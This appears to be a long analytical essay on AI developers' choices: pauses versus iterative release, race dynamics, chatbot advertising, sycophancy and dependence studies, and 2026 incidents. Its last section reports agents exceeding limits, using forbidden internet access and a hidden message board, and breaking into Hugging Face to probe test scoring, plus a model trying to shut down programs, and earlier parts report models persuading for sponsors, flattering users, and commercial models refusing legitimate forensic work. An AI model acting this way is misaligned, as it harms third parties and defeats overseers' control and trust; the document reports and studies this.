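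Sutskever later became less sure about releasing nothing. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now placed more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance". His reasons were that superintelligence might take a long time to build, and that people struggle to imagine very powerful AI and will take it seriously only when they see it. He still saw merit in working away from market pressure, but said that even a straight-shot plan would end in a gradual release, and that the question was what to release first.

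His change of mind supports part of OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, even though he had founded a company on the opposite plan. But a gradual release also brings in revenue, which a company competing with much richer rivals may need. Patel had separately argued to him that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them and engineers corrected the failures. That argument applies less well to a superintelligence, because engineers can ground the rest of the fleet after an aeroplane crash but might not be able to stop a superintelligence after it fails.

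Working in private doesn't protect a company from a less careful rival that builds superintelligence first. It also gives Safe Superintelligence little influence over other developers, who can't copy safety methods they haven't seen.

### Stopping until someone shows it is safe

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause in response. Elon Musk signed it, and his AI company, xAI, was incorporated in Nevada the same month.

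The institute's October 2025 statement went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. One advantage of a condition over a fixed date is that the pause lasts until its purpose is met. The scientists who met at Asilomar could resume their experiments once they had agreed on precautions, while the 2023 letter would have let training restart after six months even if researchers had learned nothing in that time.

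Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the fullest argument for stopping in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well in training, not by writing its goals into it. They cannot reliably tell from those numbers what the system will do once it is powerful enough to resist correction. If it then pursues a harmful goal, they may not get a second attempt. The builder should therefore have to show that the system is safe before building it, much as a nuclear operator must show that risks stay below a limit. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty, with monitoring of anyone who owns more than a handful of advanced chips.

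A reader can doubt that disaster is nearly certain and still accept most of the argument for putting safety before release or growth. That argument depends only on there being a substantial chance of an irreversible failure and no reliable way to detect the danger beforehand. Anthropic conceded the second point in 2023, when it wrote that the worst case might look like the best one until very late.

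In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would have had no good use for the time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks that slowing down to gain even a year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

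This helps advocates of a pause more than he intends. Anthropic's reason for building frontier models was that researchers needed them to study safety. If existing models can keep researchers busy almost endlessly, that reason no longer justifies building more capable ones, at least for now.

Amodei (2026) gives other reasons for opposing a halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI offers great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The benefits matter to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. As with closing Germany's nuclear reactors, a delay would harm people who are hard to identify. A ban that lasts until scientists agree superintelligence is safe could also become permanent, because they might never agree.

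The dispute over Amodei's third reason, that AI can be built safely, is about whether good engineering can reduce the risk enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks Amodei asserts without argument that this will remain true.

Calls to stop grew in the autumn of 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September over fears that AI could cause human extinction. When the company's shares began trading on 19 November, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco office and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI. Nolan reports that Coxon spoke there. The day before the protest, the Future of Life Institute had published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic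 for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

Both people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up have criticized Anthropic's safety claims as misleading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that improves itself. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, put the number of signatories at more than 1,000. The signatories include Soares, who wants to stop AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who became known under the name Beff Jezos for arguing that AI development should go faster.

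### What one company's restraint can achieve

A company that slows down by itself can delay the frontier by no more than its own lead. If it stops for six weeks and its nearest rival is four weeks behind, the world's most capable model arrives four weeks later, and the rival then leads for two weeks. If the rival is three months behind, the delay is the full six weeks. In both cases the company has six more weeks to work on its own model, which is useful as long as that model still matters.

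Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News. He would like an extra year or two for alignment research, which is longer than that lead. By his own figures, American companies could not safely gain that time even if they slowed down together, unless China also slowed or fell further behind. His plan therefore includes talks with China and continued limits on its access to advanced chips.

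The other option is to leave the race. In an invented example, three companies are equally likely to be first to build a system capable of escaping control, and only the first one matters. The careful company would lose control of its system 5 per cent of the time and the other two 15 per cent. The overall risk is

(1/3 × 5%) + (2/3 × 15%) ≈ 11.7%

If the careful company closes, the risk rises to 15 per cent, which is the usual argument for keeping it open. But suppose its presence makes every company hurry and raises each one's risk by the same proportion. With an increase of more than about 29 per cent, the world would be safer if the company had never existed. Nobody has measured either effect, so the argument that a less careful rival would take the lead is not enough on its own to settle the matter.

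Recent pauses at OpenAI give some idea of how much a developer loses by holding back. In August 2026, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI still launched a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, within four weeks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing TechCrunch, reported in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) that OpenAI has since said it stopped training and testing its most capable model in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI nevertheless remained among the leading developers.

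Anthropic's share price did not suffer from its delay either. It rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though possibly for another reason, since Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. In February, Semafor reported, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both managed short pauses within the year, although neither has tried one long enough to lose many customers.

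Longer pauses probably require an agreement. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman raised the idea of coordinating a pause with rivals. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination could be legally difficult and would need government support. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's November essay, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The company wants shared standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind.

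Developers would then have to agree on how to measure capability. OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from longer reasoning. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that getting all the frontier developers to agree will be even harder.

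### The race to the top

Anthropic's critics say that companies founded in the name of safety have repeatedly sped up the AI race. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, which owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a safer company. Each new company brought more money into the field and added another competitor.

Amodei's own work at OpenAI, where he helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, is part of the evidence. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her 2025 book *Empire of AI* that he argued for scaling up language models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, so that OpenAI would have more time to make them safe. But GPT-3's success led researchers elsewhere to ask for larger models of their own. Google had invented the underlying design, however, and someone would probably have scaled it up eventually. Any estimate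 of how much OpenAI sped this up is a guess.

Amodei replies that a careful company can start what he calls a "race to the top". He argues that its success would show that good practices are compatible with commercial success, and that rivals would copy them to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but it is Amodei's own account, and he has a strong reason to believe it. Mowshowitz adds that some candidates may praise a practice only because they think it will help them get hired.

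The best evidence for the race to the top comes from the period after the first Responsible Scaling Policy, when, according to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also built classifiers against biological weapons, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

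Governments may deserve much of the credit for AI companies' published safety policies. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their policies. OpenAI released its framework that December. Google DeepMind released its own in May 2024, days before a summit in Seoul where sixteen companies promised to write one. Anthropic's earlier policy probably made the task easier by giving the others a model to copy, but the timing does not show that they would have done nothing without it.

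Rivals did not copy the most demanding part of Anthropic's policy, its promise to pause. If they had, Anthropic would have had much less reason to drop it. Companies can also lead each other to lower their standards. OpenAI, for example, allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model.

Amodei acknowledges a tension in his strategy, because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but staying in the lead accelerates the whole field. He also says that a company that isn't leading can still push others to improve, though less strongly. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic could do much of the good from second place, it needs a better reason for being first, especially if, as he believes, its standards are still far too low for superintelligence.

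After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wants the eventual rule to be perhaps 60 to 90 days. Other developers could easily adopt a similar wait. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind does so before any law or summit pledge requires it, that will be clearer evidence for the race to the top than the safety frameworks of 2023 and 2024.

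## Advertising and engagement in chatbots

ChatGPT carried no advertisements for its first three years. Sam Altman told an audience at Harvard in May 2024 that he hated ads, and Deda's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026) quotes him calling the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". But according to Total Retail's *OpenAI to Test Ads on ChatGPT*, he said he would accept ads if nothing else could give everybody in the world access to great services.

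### Two decisions in early 2026

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on ChatGPT's free tier and its $8-a-month Go subscription. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), ads would be labelled, kept separate from answers and have no influence on them. Advertisers would not see conversations, and users could turn off personalisation. OpenAI also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It would show no ads to users it believed were under 18, and none near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Two days before the announcement, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, as Goldman noted in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026).

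Anthropic took the opposite course on 4 February, when *Claude is a space to think* promised that its chatbot would carry no sponsored links and no product placements that users did not ask for. The company gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant with ads would have to consider whether it could sell the user something, as well as what might be causing the problem. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to maximise how much time people spend with the chatbot and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be short. It adds that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company has built them into its revenue targets.

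Anthropic then bought Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots for slipping sales pitches into personal advice. Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest" because OpenAI's rules prohibited such ads. OpenAI began testing ads on 9 February, the day after the game.

### Hitzig's argument from Facebook

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned that week. She explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted. She worries about what people have already told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious beliefs. She thinks they shared this partly because they believed it had no ulterior agenda. She does not consider ads immoral, and she accepts that AI is expensive to run.

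She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules. But as advertising revenue grows, the company comes to depend on it, and rules that limit it become more expensive to keep, so managers relax them one at a time. Her evidence is Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then abolished the votes. Facebook also presented privacy changes as giving users more control, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that they had made private information public.

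Facebook's user votes are weaker evidence of advertising's influence than they appear. A vote was binding only if 30 per cent of active users took part. In the last one, in December 2012, about 88 per cent of voters wanted to keep the system, but fewer than one user in a thousand voted. Facebook could have dropped such a weak procedure under any business model. The privacy changes are better evidence that Facebook broke a promise, though the FTC did not have to establish that advertising was the motive.

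Companies also abandon promises for reasons other than advertising. Anthropic had no advertisers when it dropped its promise to pause training, and it promised to keep Claude free of ads that same month. Hitzig's argument therefore supports a wider conclusion than the one she draws: a developer's promise is at risk whenever keeping it would hurt the developer's business, and advertising is one way this can happen.

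### Who pays for free use

OpenAI argues that ads pay for the service for people who can't or won't subscribe. By August 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, and every reply costs money to produce. People who dislike ads can buy a more expensive plan, or stay on the free one and accept fewer messages. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* concludes that the vast majority of consumers will accept some ads in exchange for a free service, although its poll included only 409 people and was not representative.

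Altman responded to the Super Bowl commercials by saying that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people. The objection has merit, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has far fewer free users to support, so refusing ads costs it little. In its announcement, Anthropic concedes that the choice has "tradeoffs" and that other companies might reasonably choose differently. It also says it will be transparent about its reasons if it ever needs to revisit the policy, so it can withdraw the promise. These points don't refute Anthropic's reasoning about incentives, but outsiders can infer little from the decision about what Anthropic would do if it had a billion free users.

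OpenAI's case also has a gap, because free access needs funding but that funding need not come from advertising. Hitzig proposes that businesses using AI to replace paid work pay a surcharge to fund access for everyone else, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund for rural service. A developer that tried this alone would probably lose customers to cheaper rivals. A single company could more easily adopt her other proposals. It could keep ads but give an independent board, including users' representatives, binding authority over what conversational data advertisers may benefit from. Or it could hand control of the data to a cooperative with a legal duty to its members, like the Swiss organisation MIDATA, which manages health records.

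Poorer free users may also see more ads. Four researchers ran more than 127,000 conversations through 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts, designed to resemble people of different incomes and races, and collected 3,602 ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the odds of seeing an ad were 2 per cent lower for every extra $1,000 of median household income, or about 18 per cent lower for an extra $10,000. The researchers found no significant difference by race. They could not explain the link with income, and it does not show that OpenAI targets poorer people. But if the pattern holds for real users, the people whose access the ads are meant to protect also see the most ads.

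### What has happened to the rules since

ChatGPT's ads grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. By October they had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

OpenAI's rules for ads in ChatGPT also changed. The table compares the launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), with two later pages: *Ad policies*, last updated on 20 November, and the help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

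| | At launch in February 2026 | Later rules |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded conversations | Those near sensitive or regulated topics | Sensitive personal ones, but not all medical, legal or financial advice |
| Who sees ads | Logged-in adults on Free and Go | Logged-out users as well |
| Which ad comes first | The most relevant | Depends on relevance and advertisers' bids, among other things |
| Where ads appear | Below the answer | Also, in a test, while ChatGPT generates an image |
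| Influence on answers | None | None |

In April, two months after launch, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. In August it began to accept ads from American lawyers. OpenAI updated the page containing its February announcement that month, but the page still includes the original exclusion. Showing ads to logged-out users also weakens the protection for children, because OpenAI has no account from which to estimate these users' ages. OpenAI says the ads they see are suitable for all audiences.

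OpenAI had said in February that it would expand as its safeguards matured, so not every one of these changes can fairly be called a broken promise. Its rules still include the commitments it said would "always remain true", on independent answers, private conversations and user control. The researchers with the simulated accounts found the ads clearly separated from the answers. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) cites a finding that ads appeared on 28.69 per cent of commercial health prompts, but rightly warns that these were shopping queries, where the rules allow ads, and not prompts from people describing their illnesses.

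Ten months is too short to test Hitzig's prediction, which depends on advertising becoming hard to give up. OpenAI's revenue was already running at more than $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, so ads bring in less than a twentieth of it, whereas Meta earns nearly all its revenue from ads. But OpenAI began to loosen its rules on where ads may go and who may buy them while it could still easily have done without the money.

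The remaining exclusions also depend on software recognising a sensitive conversation, and *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, casts doubt on whether a chatbot can do this reliably. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million of the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week. If all of them were on a tier with ads, a filter that caught 99 per cent of these conversations would still leave 12,000 people a week who might see an ad during one.

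### If ads did influence answers

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what would happen if a company dropped the rule on independent answers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, they asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose an e-book to keep. They secretly designated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading AI models.

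| How the sponsored books were promoted | Share choosing one |
|---|---|
| Higher place in search results | 22.4% |
| First place in the chatbot's list | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Placement alone had little effect, and the difference between search and chat was too small to rule out chance. Persuasion nearly tripled the rate, and labels did not significantly reduce it, which matters because labelling is one of OpenAI's main safeguards. A label helps when the ad is in a box below the answer and the reader can ignore it, but it helps much less when the chatbot giving the advice is also selling the product. When the chatbot hid its purpose, only about 15 per cent of participants noticed any bias.

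The participants were choosing a free book, and they may resist persuasion more when spending their own money on a mortgage. Most of those who kept their book instead of taking a dollar still wanted it after learning which books were sponsored, so the chatbots did not usually push people into choices they regretted.

In other tests, the models had more harmful products to promote. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study in which a travel assistant had a sponsorship deal with certain airlines. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of trials, although it cost about twice as much as the alternative. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1 per cent. In another test, a user described money troubles to a model instructed to promote payday lenders. Two older OpenAI models brought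 up a payday loan in all 200 trials. OpenAI's current rules would keep ads out of that conversation, but the experiment suggests that the models themselves would not have refused to promote the loan.

These studies show how much OpenAI's promise of independent answers is worth to users and how much it costs the company to keep. Outsiders can currently check that ads appear separately from the answers, but not that the ads don't influence them. Auditors could begin by repeatedly asking the same shopping questions on paid and free accounts and comparing how often the answers favour current advertisers.

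### The update that flattered users

ChatGPT's best-known failure of this kind happened before it had any ads. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon found it absurdly flattering. It praised bad business plans and encouraged people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

On 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, and the new signal weakened the existing one that had limited flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter its users or agree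 with them too readily, and it released the model on the basis of the test and trial results.

The New York Times reported that November that users in the trial were also more likely to return to the flattering version each day. It added that in October, with a safer model proving less popular, the head of ChatGPT had set a goal of raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement in January that it does not optimise for time spent, since a company can pursue daily visits without trying to make each one longer. But daily visits are also a form of engagement, and the statement does not rule out optimising for them.

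Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that the problem went well beyond one update. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of these posts.

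They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a franker one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. A developer that trains on ratings, or chooses between versions by how many users come back, will therefore tend to end up with a flattering model without anyone intending it. In much the same way, X's feed came to promote posts that made people angry.

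### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do after one conversation. Longer trials have had less clear results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

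In a four-week trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so when average loneliness fell slightly, the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or the time of year was responsible.

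The random assignment shows that design affects use. People assigned the engaging voice spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. The effect of design on wellbeing is less certain. The March 2025 version of the study reports that, after adjusting for time spent, people assigned to voice were slightly less lonely than those assigned to text. That adjustment can distort the comparison because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. A later paper, *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), describes the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

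Trials with better comparison groups have had mixed results. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either talked to Replika, a companion chatbot, or played word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social lives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none, with 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. Flattery made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying. The effect may depend on how the chatbot behaves, since the second trial varied flattery while the first compared having a companion chatbot with not having one.

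Surveys are the only evidence on chatbot use over a year. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. It linked sustained companionship with the characters to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Participants had also chosen to use the service themselves, so other changes in their lives could explain the link. As with social media, a small average effect would not rule out serious harm to a few users.

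### Lawsuits over users' deaths

Families have sued over some of these possible cases of harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of intense conversations with one of the service's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and families in several other states on undisclosed terms.

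In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster dependence and rushed its safety testing. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its protections. Seven more suits followed in California in November, four of them over suicides. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions.

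By early 2026 no jury had decided whether a chatbot was responsible for a user's death. Lawsuits over these deaths have better records than those over social media feeds because transcripts preserve what the chatbot wrote, although they cannot show what the person would have done without it. The alleged harms happened before ChatGPT carried ads, so if the families who sued are right, a chatbot can cause such harm without advertising.

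### How each kind of revenue rewards use

Subscriptions reward engagement less directly than ads do. In an invented example, each reply costs a company 0.2 cents. If a subscriber paying $20 a month goes from 100 replies a month to 1,000, the company's costs rise from $0.20 to $2.00, so it earns $1.80 less from her. A free user sees an ad on 5 per cent of replies, and each ad earns 10 cents. If he makes the same change, costs rise by the same $1.80, but ad revenue rises from $0.50 to $5.00, so the company earns $2.70 more.

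However, the subscriber has to renew. If heavier use makes her ten percentage points more likely to renew, the company gains about $2 a month, enough to cancel the extra cost. Subscriptions therefore reward companies for making chatbots hard to give up, and a lonely user's attachment keeps her subscribed as effectively as good advice does. Companies with free products and no ads have a similar incentive when investors value them by their number of users.

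OpenAI says that most ad campaigns in ChatGPT now pay for clicks or aim at results such as purchases, so revenue does not simply depend on how long people spend chatting. A short conversation about mattresses may earn a good deal, while a long one about grief should earn nothing because the rules exclude ads from it. This makes the business more like a search engine than like Facebook. The main danger advertising adds is that the company gains from steering people towards a sale, and the book experiment suggests that most people would not notice the steering.

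The evidence suggests that flattery and dependence come primarily from training chatbots on ratings and choosing models by how many users return. Claude still carries this risk even though Anthropic refuses ads, because Anthropic also has subscribers to keep. Any developer can reduce the risk by testing for flattery before each launch and blocking models that fail, even if users like them.

OpenAI could test whether ads make users more dependent on ChatGPT. As it introduces ads country by country, it could keep a randomly chosen group of free users ad-free for a year, with the same message limits as those who see ads. If ads change nothing except the space below the answer, the two groups should be equally dependent at the end of the year.

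## What AI incidents show about learning from release

OpenAI defends iterative deployment partly by predicting that developers who put their systems to use will notice failures in time to prevent worse ones. Several incidents in 2026 tested this prediction. In some, AI models got past their developers' restrictions, and in others the models misused internet access they already had.

Most of these failures happened during training, testing or staff use, so they reveal more about how quickly companies notice problems than about the benefits of releasing a model to everyone. A company can learn from a failure in time only if the failure appears early, people recognise it as a failure, and they can undo it. In 2026 companies had the most trouble recognising failures.

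### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's best example is a model for long-running tasks that it gave to a limited group of staff. The company saw the model misbehave, paused access, and restored it several weeks before describing the episode on 20 July. OpenAI does not say how long after the first misbehaviour it paused access, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly it reacted.

Little harm reached outsiders. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to report a result only on the company's internal messaging system, but the model also posted it on a public site where people compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other competitors had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This leak probably helped the contest, but OpenAI could not have taken the information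 back if it had been dangerous.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions with new safeguards switched on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. In one of the missed actions, the model tried to shut down every program it could on one machine, but the command timed out. People with work running on that machine might have rated the attempt as more severe.

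OpenAI concludes that it was able to "find and address gaps before expanding access". That seems right for this model, because the company had few users to watch and could switch the model off.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that conclusion on 20 July, the day it discovered a much larger failure. Its investigators linked the company's own AI agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and OpenAI announced this the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack to tests of the company's models' hacking ability, and mainly to a research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off many of its usual safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do without them.

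The table combines that account with the technical report that OpenAI published alongside it.

| 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent use an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to one of the hacking tests | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
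| 5 July | Another alert followed an outage | OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | It did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | It asked Hugging Face the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A further alert led investigators to the agents | It stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

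The failure was visible more than six weeks before the attack. On 27 June the responders traced the activity to the right test and saw that agents were using a message board. They had many of the facts they needed but let the test continue. OpenAI had made a similar mistake in 2025, when it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Before the attack, OpenAI already monitored models' reasoning in many training runs and in most of its staff's coding work, but not in these tests.

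Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days but did not know who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI later found that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion reached five customer datasets.

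Other developers' safeguards also slowed Hugging Face's investigation. The company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, which refused the material because it looked like an attack. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and finished in hours what would usually take days. This lends some support to Mark Zuckerberg's claim that open models make AI safer, although attackers can download the same model. It also suggests that developers who restrict a model's hacking skills should arrange in advance for victims of an attack to get access to them.

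Afterwards, OpenAI built more isolated test environments, and it now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. Staff must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule directly addresses the mistake of 27 June. In late August, the company was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for completing tasks.

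### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at the company and examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

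The investigators also explained more precisely why the agents attacked. OpenAI describes a search for answers to the test as a main reason. METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers but believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The scoring system made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

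This difference affects which remedy would work. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them. Many had received tasks that were impossible as set. There were 198 tasks, out of the test's 898, that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, which addresses the incentive more directly.

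OpenAI chose the period that METR could examine and could redact anything that was not already public. The investigation did not cover the earlier failures in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the company's planned remedies. There was so much material that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It says that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions in editing the report, but it stands by its conclusions.

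In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the kind of access that American air-crash investigators have. METR has also asked for more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants outsiders to answer, such as whether the models learned to misbehave in particular training runs and whether a developer's remedies would work. Such an investigation could take months, and by then the developer may have trained another model.

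### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

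The critics' reading and OpenAI's are compatible because they concern different people. OpenAI found a gap in its safeguards before it gave a model to more users, which protected those users. But Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the experiment and had to clean up afterwards. James Short made a similar objection to Aaron Wildavsky's defence of trial and error.

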